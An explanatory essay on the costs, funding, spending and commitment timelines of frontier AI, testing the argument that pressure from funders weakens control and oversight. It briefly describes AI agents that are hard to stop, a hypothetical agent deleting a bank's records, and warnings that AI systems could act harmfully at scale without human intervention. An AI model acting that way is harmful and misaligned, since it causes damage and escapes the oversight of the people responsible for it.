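# The cost, funding and data needs of frontier AI, and the incentives they create

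## How frontier AI is built and paid for, and the argument from cost to control

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer releases it. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and all but the richest rely on outside funding. One argument holds that the cost of building these models creates a safety risk. In this argument, funders who put in billions expect a profit, which has to come from selling AI widely. That means connecting it to people's data and to the internet, and a system so widely used and connected is harder to control. Judging the argument requires a rough understanding of how developers make these models and who pays for the work.

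### How a developer makes a model

Development starts with pre-training. The developer gathers a training corpus, a stored collection of text, computer code, images and other material, much of it from the web. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In a language model, the training software shows the network a passage, has it predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Any grammar or chemistry the network learns comes from these corrections rather than from rules written by engineers. Once the developer has collected the corpus, pre-training needs no live connection to the internet.

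After pre-training, a model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In one method, human raters (or another model) compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests, and training makes the approaches that succeed more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

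The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or do work. Every answer uses computing power, and a model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it replies uses far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training. Developers therefore keep spending after pre-training ends, and they face costs that grow with sales as well as those that come before the first sale.

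All these stages run on specialised chips, which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. The industry measures the size of data centres by the electricity they draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, says in *Trends in AI* that a gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. In *The finances of AI*, it puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Many of the chips can be used for either training or inference, so a developer short of capacity has to choose between its researchers and its paying customers.

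### Who pays, and what they can claim

Venture investors buy shares in a private company and usually see no money until somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, get more complex terms. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had obtained, to varying degrees, shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, rights to revenue, rights to be consulted, and a promise that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Chip suppliers can claim payment for their hardware and, where they have also invested, a shareholder's stake in their customer. Lenders can claim interest and repayment on fixed dates, whatever the developer earns. Public shareholders can claim whatever value is left after everyone else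 has been paid, and they normally get a vote. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that these shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. Governments can claim a shareholder's return if they invest through a state fund, a service if they are customers, and compliance with conditions if they give subsidies.

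When people say that funders "need" returns, they may mean the claims of shareholders or those of lenders and cloud companies, which put much more pressure on a company. A shareholder who gets nothing has made a bad investment, but an unpaid lender can call a default, and a cloud company with a non-cancellable commitment (a contract to pay for computing capacity whether or not the developer uses it) can demand its money even in a bad year. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

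### Control and oversight

Control here means the developer's ability to limit what its system does, and to correct or stop it. Oversight means the ability of people outside the developer to see what the developer does and make it change course. Either can exist without the other. A secretive company whose models did exactly as it wished would have full control and be under no oversight. Inspectors with access to every document and the power to halt a release might still find that the company's engineers cannot reliably stop their own agents.

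Control also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The argument from cost applies to any reduction in control, including when a company tests less than it would like to or notices a fault a week late.

### The argument in five premises

1. Building at the frontier costs more than anyone but large outside funders can pay.
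2. Developers commit the money years ahead, before they know what their systems will earn.
3. Funders therefore need returns that only wide commercial use can give.
4. Wide commercial use needs broad data and internet access.
5. These pressures and connections weaken control and oversight.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that accounts and contracts can largely settle, though a company such as Google, which can pay out of its other businesses, fits premise 1 poorly. Premise 3 is a claim about incentives, and it depends heavily on the word "only". A few very large licensing deals, a government contract or a patient owner might satisfy funders without the company offering a model to millions of people.

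Premise 4 is mostly a factual claim, but it combines training data and live internet access, which people often confuse. Training data comes from a stored corpus. Live internet access is a product feature that lets a running system read from or act on outside computers. A developer could train a model on a huge corpus and then run it on a machine with no outside connection, so evidence that models need vast amounts of text doesn't show that they need internet access.

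Premise 5 combines a factual question, which bears on control, with a question about incentives, which bears on oversight. The factual question is whether an agent with access to outside computers is harder to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leans towards yes, because agents act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. The question about incentives is whether managers who need revenue will shorten their tests. The report is more guarded on this. It says that the pace of development "can create pressure" to put speed ahead of risk management, and that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

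The probability that all five premises are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, and it is usually lower. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The premises here are not independent, since a company with heavier commitments is also more likely to need wide sales, so the real figure could be higher than that.

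Part of the argument could hold even if premise 4 is false, because premise 5 rests on pressures as well as connections, and the pressures do not depend on premise 4. Someone who thinks commercial products could do without internet access can still believe that a company in need of revenue will release too early. That argument is shorter and has a narrower conclusion. Refuting the full argument would not show that control is safe either, because a state laboratory with no investors could lose control of a system for purely technical reasons.

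### The rival view

The opposing view accepts premise 1 but draws the opposite conclusion. If only a few organisations can afford to build frontier AI, a regulator has few to watch, and they are easy to spot because they need enormous buildings, large electricity contracts and chips from a small number of suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Reading twelve frameworks is manageable, whereas inspecting every university and start-up in the world would not be. However, a government would find it harder to make twelve rich companies change course than to identify them.

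Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic sells models to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible, since a bank will not keep paying for an agent that deletes its records. However, customers pay for systems that do what they ask, which gives developers only some incentive to build systems that they can stop, and little incentive to open themselves to outside inspection.

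How a developer sells a model also affects how much control it keeps. OpenAI's first commercial product was an API, a service through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. When OpenAI (2020) released it, the company argued that hosting made misuse easier to deal with, because it could vet customers and cut them off, whereas nobody can adjust access to a model after publishing it. This is a difficulty for the argument from cost, because a laboratory under no commercial pressure might give its models away, and would then have less control over them than a company that rents them out. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit funded by donations, promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code.

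### Who first made the argument

Parts of the argument from cost to control predate the high cost of frontier AI. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller argued that a firm trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most human work, would have incentives to act against the public interest. He explained the reasoning again in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Miller supposed that the firm could fail, make its investors rich, or create something that destroys the value of money, perhaps by destroying humanity. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of making its investors rich. Under a cautious plan, the other nine chances leave them with worthless shares in a world where money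 still has value, so they would have done better to invest elsewhere. Under a reckless plan, the other nine chances end in catastrophe, and no other investment would have paid off either. An investor who counts only the futures in which money still matters will prefer the reckless plan.

Luke Muehlhauser, the interviewer, objected that investors could refuse. Miller answered that a self-interested investor considers how much their own money changes the odds of disaster, and that it hardly changes them if someone else would fund the project anyway. Robin Hanson, another economist, thought it extreme to assume that one firm would build the whole system in one go and that the world would change overnight. He expected an industry of many firms, each adding a small improvement. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks such a sudden leap sufficiently unlikely.

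Without the leap, all that remains of Miller's case is the general idea that a funder's interest can differ from the public's and that each funder can disclaim responsibility. The case does not support premise 3, because Miller's investor profits when AGI arrives and does not need a product on sale before then.

OpenAI came to link the cost of AI to the need for commercial funding over several years, and partly against its own intentions. In its 2015 announcement, it argued the opposite, that because its research was "free from financial obligations", it could better focus on a positive human impact. By early 2017, according to an account it published in March 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), its leaders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The company wrote that account to answer a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders,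 and had reason to present the need for money as unavoidable. The account also quotes a December 2018 email in which Musk gave the same estimate.

Premise 1 appears in public in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could take investors' money in return for a limited share of profits. It said it needed to invest billions in computing, staff and supercomputers. In the same post, however, OpenAI rejected the step to commercial use, saying it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had created safe AGI. In July Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, announced Microsoft's investment in a second post. There OpenAI (2019) called a product the most obvious way to cover costs, but declined to build one because doing so "would mean changing our focus". It would license technology instead.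 Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling the results, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2019). That October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019).

The API went on sale in June 2020, fifteen months after OpenAI had said that it would focus on technology rather than products. OpenAI described commercial products as one way "to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It put this more bluntly in December 2024, writing that to raise more capital by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, "So we built our first product" (OpenAI, 2024). This is the clearest statement of the path from premise 1 to premise 3 by anyone who had followed it. However, it comes from a single company, which was then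 arguing for a corporate structure that investors would prefer. It also doesn't fully support the word "wide", because the first API was a private trial for approved customers, and ChatGPT, the product for everyone, came two years later.

Legal scholars have taken up part of premise 5. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a risk of "amoral drift", in which a company slides away from its social mission. It finds AI start-ups especially exposed because they rely so heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. It also argues that employees who hold shares can push a company in the same direction as investors do, so a structure that restrains only investors may not be enough.

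Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus contains several of the argument's premises. The company has agreed to buy computing from Amazon until April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that models might develop too fast for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School connects the funding to the risk, saying that the company wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety. However, companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,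 and warning that two things may happen is different from claiming that one causes the other.

Premise 4 has the least documented history of the five. The closest material in these documents is a finding by FTC staff that some partnerships let cloud companies and developers share training data. This connects funding to data but has no bearing on whether a product needs the internet.

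## What it costs to train and develop a frontier model

Premise 1, that only large outside funders can pay for frontier AI, depends on cost estimates that are hard to compare because "training cost" can mean at least four different sums. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives reasonable estimates of $40 million for one of these sums and $800 million for another.

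### Four meanings of "training cost"

The $40 million is the amortised cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. A developer that owns its chips still has them after the run, so amortised cost includes only the electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come on sale, so Cottier and colleagues based their depreciation rate on the historical improvement in computing power per dollar. At that rate, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year, and the hardware loses about 37 cents of value an hour for every $10,000 it was worth when the run began. Amortised cost is the right measure for judging whether a model earns back what its training run used up.

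Someone who doesn't know what a developer paid for its chips can estimate the cost of training by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an hourly cloud rental price. These estimates are about twice as high on average as those based on what the developer paid, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues' summary of their work. Part of the gap arises because developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, and so pay less than the public price. Rental cost is useful for comparing models, where a consistent method matters more than the exact amount.

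The $800 million is the purchase price of the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. It is twenty times the amortised cost because the hardware keeps most of its value after the run and is used for later work. Purchase price is the right measure of the barrier to entry and of the money at risk, because somebody has to put up that amount before training can start. Often the developer is not the one who does. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from cloud companies under long contracts.

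The broadest measure of cost is everything a company spends on R&D compute and research staff. R&D compute includes experiments, generating synthetic data (training material that models write), training models that the company never releases, and the final training runs. This total matters most for premise 1, because a company that could afford a final run but not the experiments that lead up to it wouldn't know what to run.

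### From arithmetic operations to dollars

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, but outsiders can often estimate its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that Epoch AI uses to turn this number into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

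A GPU is the type of chip used for most AI training. Its peak FLOP per second is its top speed, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying by 3,600 converts FLOP per second to FLOP per hour.

Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 400 million GPU-hours. Renting the chips would cost $0.8 billion at $2 per GPU-hour, $0.6 billion at $1.50 and $1.2 billion at $3. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 167,000 chips running without a break.

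The 35% utilisation figure is optimistic, since it is the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. At 15%, the same run costs $1.9 billion even at $2 an hour. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, so the figure is very uncertain. At 10%, the run would cost $2.8 billion. One model can therefore cost several times as much as another trained with the same amount of compute, depending on how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

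When the formula uses market rental prices, it gives the cost of renting the hardware for a model's final training run. This cost excludes salaries, experiments and failed runs.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues used Epoch AI's database of notable models to estimate how the cost of a final training run had changed over time. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. For each model, they found or estimated the chip type and the number of chip-hours, then priced the hardware using historical purchase and rental prices. Their summary covers 45 models, and one version of the paper covers 41. The amortised cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. Using rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5 or 2.6, depending on the version of the paper. The choice of method therefore has little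 effect on the trend, though it greatly changes the estimated cost of any one model.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They found that hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, research staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. Across the larger set of models, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and energy, and most of the rest went on other server parts and the network that links the servers. The staff figures include equity, which is hard to value in a young company. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%.

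The study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Its estimates for compute and chips imply roughly the same rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Over three years, the old growth rate of 2.4 times a year multiplies costs by 14, and the new rate of 3.5 multiplies them by 43.

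Individual models don't always follow the trend. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, cost around $500 million to train. It also argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was less capable at many useful tasks.

OpenAI could do this because post-training had improved. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million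 on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run cost less. Learning to use the new methods took many experiments, and OpenAI reportedly projected that its R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

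### How much of the money goes on final runs

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with about a tenth of that going on the final training runs of models it released. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which reached the press. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute written off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024 and added the $3 billion for training. To estimate the cost of the final runs, it assumed that GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, had used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the training FLOP and applied standard assumptions about utilisation and price.

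That evidence comes from one company in one year. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models that each company released about three months later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rental price and any unpublished FLOP counts.

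| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share going to final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research that went into them. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only rented computing and excludes the servers it owns, so its true share may be below 12.3%. OpenAI's share depends on the guess that it wrote off its research compute over two years. If it used four years instead, it spent about $7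 billion on R&D compute and its share falls to 7%.

The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix faults or wait for the next test, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. None of these problems is big enough alone to make final runs the majority.

OpenAI's 2024 spending was about ten times the cost of its final training runs, which casts doubt on Cottier and colleagues' earlier assumption that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, because a company's total includes basic research and abandoned models that belong to no particular release. But the total is the relevant figure for premise 1, since the company's funders pay for the failures too.

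### What developers spend in a year

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, under Epoch AI's two-year assumption. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a court in May that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI describes this as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at about $17 billion, and says R&D and inference each took about half.

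Leaked accounts allow a rough check on the 2025 figure. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that R&D expenses were $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of computing. The cost of revenue, probably mostly inference, was $7.5 billion. Together, the Microsoft payments and the cost of revenue come to about $18 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure. The other $8.6 billion of R&D expense had to cover staff and any other suppliers, so people remain a large part of the cost of research even at this scale.

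The $50 billion for 2026 was a forecast, and may prove too low. OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The $45 billion in that title is cash spent minus cash received, so it isn't directly comparable to a compute budget. Early in 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI has revised such forecasts several times, so they are a better guide to its plans than to what it will spend.

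Anthropic's spending started lower and has grown faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for the first six months of 2026, and the Turkish magazine article *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (Ekonomist, 2026) reports that nine-month spending rose 329% to $14.4 billion. Together, these press figures would leave only about $5.5 billion for the third quarter, which appears to contradict You's figure.

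The Turkish article seems to have mistaken an increase for a total. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), spending rose *by* $14.4 billion, or 329%. If $14.4 billion is 329% of the earlier amount, Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. Subtracting the first half's $8.95 billion leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, in line with You's figure. If $14.4 billion were the total, Anthropic would have spent $3.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $2.33 billion in the first half. Its quarterly spending would then have dropped that summer, which would be odd in a year when the company was growing very fast.

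Anthropic uses most of its computing for work other than serving customers. Of the $8.95 billion, Tom's Hardware attributes $2.38 billion to paying customers and at most $640 million to free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. This is consistent with a Financial Times report, relayed by Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, that about a quarter of capacity serves paying customers. The $5.93 billion includes staff using Claude for everyday work, so not all of it is strictly R&D compute. Even so, Anthropic may well have spent more on R&D compute in six months of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2024.

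| Developer and period | All compute | Part for R&D | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about $5 billion | investor documents, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | estimates by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion | not known | forecast given in court |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about $4.1 billion | press reports collected by Epoch AI |
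| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most about $6 billion to $6.6 billion, including internal use | prospectus, as analysed by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | not known | Josh You |

Comparable sums for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are harder to find, because their parent companies also use the same kinds of chips for other purposes. Epoch AI instead estimates each lab's computing capacity as the number of H100 chips that would match it. At the end of 2025 it put OpenAI at about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory at 1 million and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

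These capacities help explain why final training runs take such a small share of the money. An H100 has the same peak speed as the H800 in the worked example, so OpenAI's whole fleet could have supplied the 400 million GPU-hours in about ten days. The chips would have been free for experiments and customers for the rest of the year.

### What followers pay

Some companies build strong models for a small fraction of these sums, which is the main difficulty for premise 1. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In its December 2024 technical report for its V3 model, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The worked example above uses the same rent but more than 140 times as many hours.

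DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is the rental cost of the final training run. Its report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff and the purchase price of the chips. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the cost of other models' final runs, such as the hundreds of millions of dollars that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. V3 still looks cheap on that basis. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute is not a comparable figure, because it covers a whole research programme.

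The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give a better idea of what a follower's programme costs. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, which is 25 times DeepSeek's figure for V3 and about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third of OpenAI's figure. These amounts exclude salaries. Some of the gap with OpenAI reflects smaller ambitions and less capable models, but part of it may be a saving, because a follower doesn't have to discover everything for itself.

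A follower can read the leaders' papers, pick up rumours, or study how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible saves money, because the follower can stop exploring alternatives. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this through more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but consider this weak evidence of distillation because the model could have learned it from AI-written text on the web.

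If followers skip much of the exploration, a larger share of their R&D compute should go to final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. The final-run shares are therefore weak evidence that followers save on experiments. The distillation reports and the large difference in total spending are stronger evidence.

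Waiting also makes a given capability cheaper. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the $0.8 billion run would cost about $0.54 billion a year later with the same method. Better methods, such as the new post-training, can cut the cost much further. The cost of using models is falling similarly for customers. Anthropic claims, according to Tom's Hardware, that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because it has a lower price and is more efficient.

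The time a follower has to wait is harder to estimate. Common estimates put open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, about four months behind the best closed models. Benchmarks may understate this lag, because distillation can teach a model to do well on familiar kinds of question without making it equally reliable at long or unusual work. Open-weight developers also include one of the world's richest companies, Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models.

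A four-month lag is too short to explain the followers' low costs. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, matching a frontier run from four months ago takes about 58% of the compute of one today. That saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the gap between OpenAI and MiniMax. Any larger saving has to come from better methods, learning what the leaders have found out, or settling for a less capable model.

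The low costs may not last either. To stay a fixed distance behind, a follower has to increase its training compute as fast as the leaders do. If MiniMax's R&D compute spending grew 3.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for training costs, it would rise from $141 million to about $490 million after one year and $1.7 billion after two. Distillation can slow this growth, but only while the leaders keep selling access to their models and fail to detect the copying.

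Building the most capable models costs billions of dollars a year. A few companies have come close to what the leaders could do some months earlier for hundreds of millions, and the price of any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Premise 1 is therefore right about companies that intend to lead, except those that can pay out of other businesses, but too strong as a claim about everyone who builds a good model. Followers need much less outside money, though they still need some, and MiniMax and Z.ai both turned to the stock market for it. Followers also earn less. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lagging behind is probably not the only reason, but the revenue gap gives a company with ambitions beyond its home market some reason to spend what leading requires.

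## How long the money is committed before results are known

Under premise 2, developers commit money years before they know what their systems will earn. The wait is shorter for developers that already have a working data centre, because they can train and release a model in less than a year once their experiments are done. Developers that need a new site also have to wait for power, buildings and chips.

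### From decision to revenue

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimated how long the physical stages take. The figures for the later stages come from estimates of particular models.

| Stage | Usual duration | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | 2 to 3 years if the site needs its own large power plant | The largest US plants have taken 2 to 6 years |
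| Construction | 1 to 2 years, or 1 to 3 for a gigawatt site | xAI built Colossus, its first large data centre, in 122 days |
| Chip orders | About 6 months | Meta waited 6 months for 10,000 chips |
| Experiments | No fixed length | They run alongside the other stages |
| Final training run | Several months | Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 |
| Testing and release | About 3 months | Denain and Wu's allowance for two Chinese developers |

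The final training run is unlikely to get much longer. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. But it expects little benefit from runs longer than about nine months, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that is still training.

Some stages overlap, since a developer can order chips while the buildings go up. Suppose a gigawatt site takes two years to build, the chips arrive as it opens, the final training run lasts five months and testing takes three. The developer then earns its first revenue from the new model 32 months after the decision to build. It can earn revenue from the site sooner by running older models for customers.

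A forecast made 32 months ahead can be very wrong when revenue changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

A developer that rents computing capacity avoids the construction work but still has to commit early. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and some of its contracts are for capacity further ahead. Part of the capacity it has reserved on Google's chips will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

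Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it buys too little capacity and may not earn enough to pay for it if it buys too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen.

### Whether larger projects take longer

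Epoch AI argues that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing. Investors don't know what more computing will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the results of each step before paying for the next. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days. A larger step requires it to buy chips, and a still larger one requires new buildings and power plants. A step of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors therefore wait longer for results as the sums increase.

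In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI has more than $15 billion worth of computing, and that stock grows by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to about 2035.

The estimate of a year is rough. Later in the same article, Epoch AI uses a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. It also acknowledges that determined builders can finish faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus. The argument concerns a company's total computing power, so a single training run could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if the company gave it a larger share of the chips.

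So far the predicted slowdown is hard to see. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023 but still very fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth in the example. Quartz (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, reported that five gigawatt-scale data centres were due to open that year, and that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months.

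Some of the largest projects have long lead times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts January 2028 for the first phase alone of Hyperion, a Meta site that Epoch AI had earlier expected to take four to five years in all. But funders haven't waited for results between steps, although the argument assumed they would. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Lenders agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). That supports premise 2, because companies that waited for each step to pay would be committing money on much better evidence.

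It is too early to say that Epoch AI was wrong, because the data centres that opened in 2026 mostly resulted from earlier decisions, and the longest delays Epoch AI predicts apply to projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Sunk costs, commitments and options

A sunk cost is money the company has already paid and can't get back, such as the electricity for a finished training run. It is irrelevant to a rational choice, because it stays the same whatever the company does next. Managers sometimes make the mistake of continuing a bad project because they have spent so much on it.

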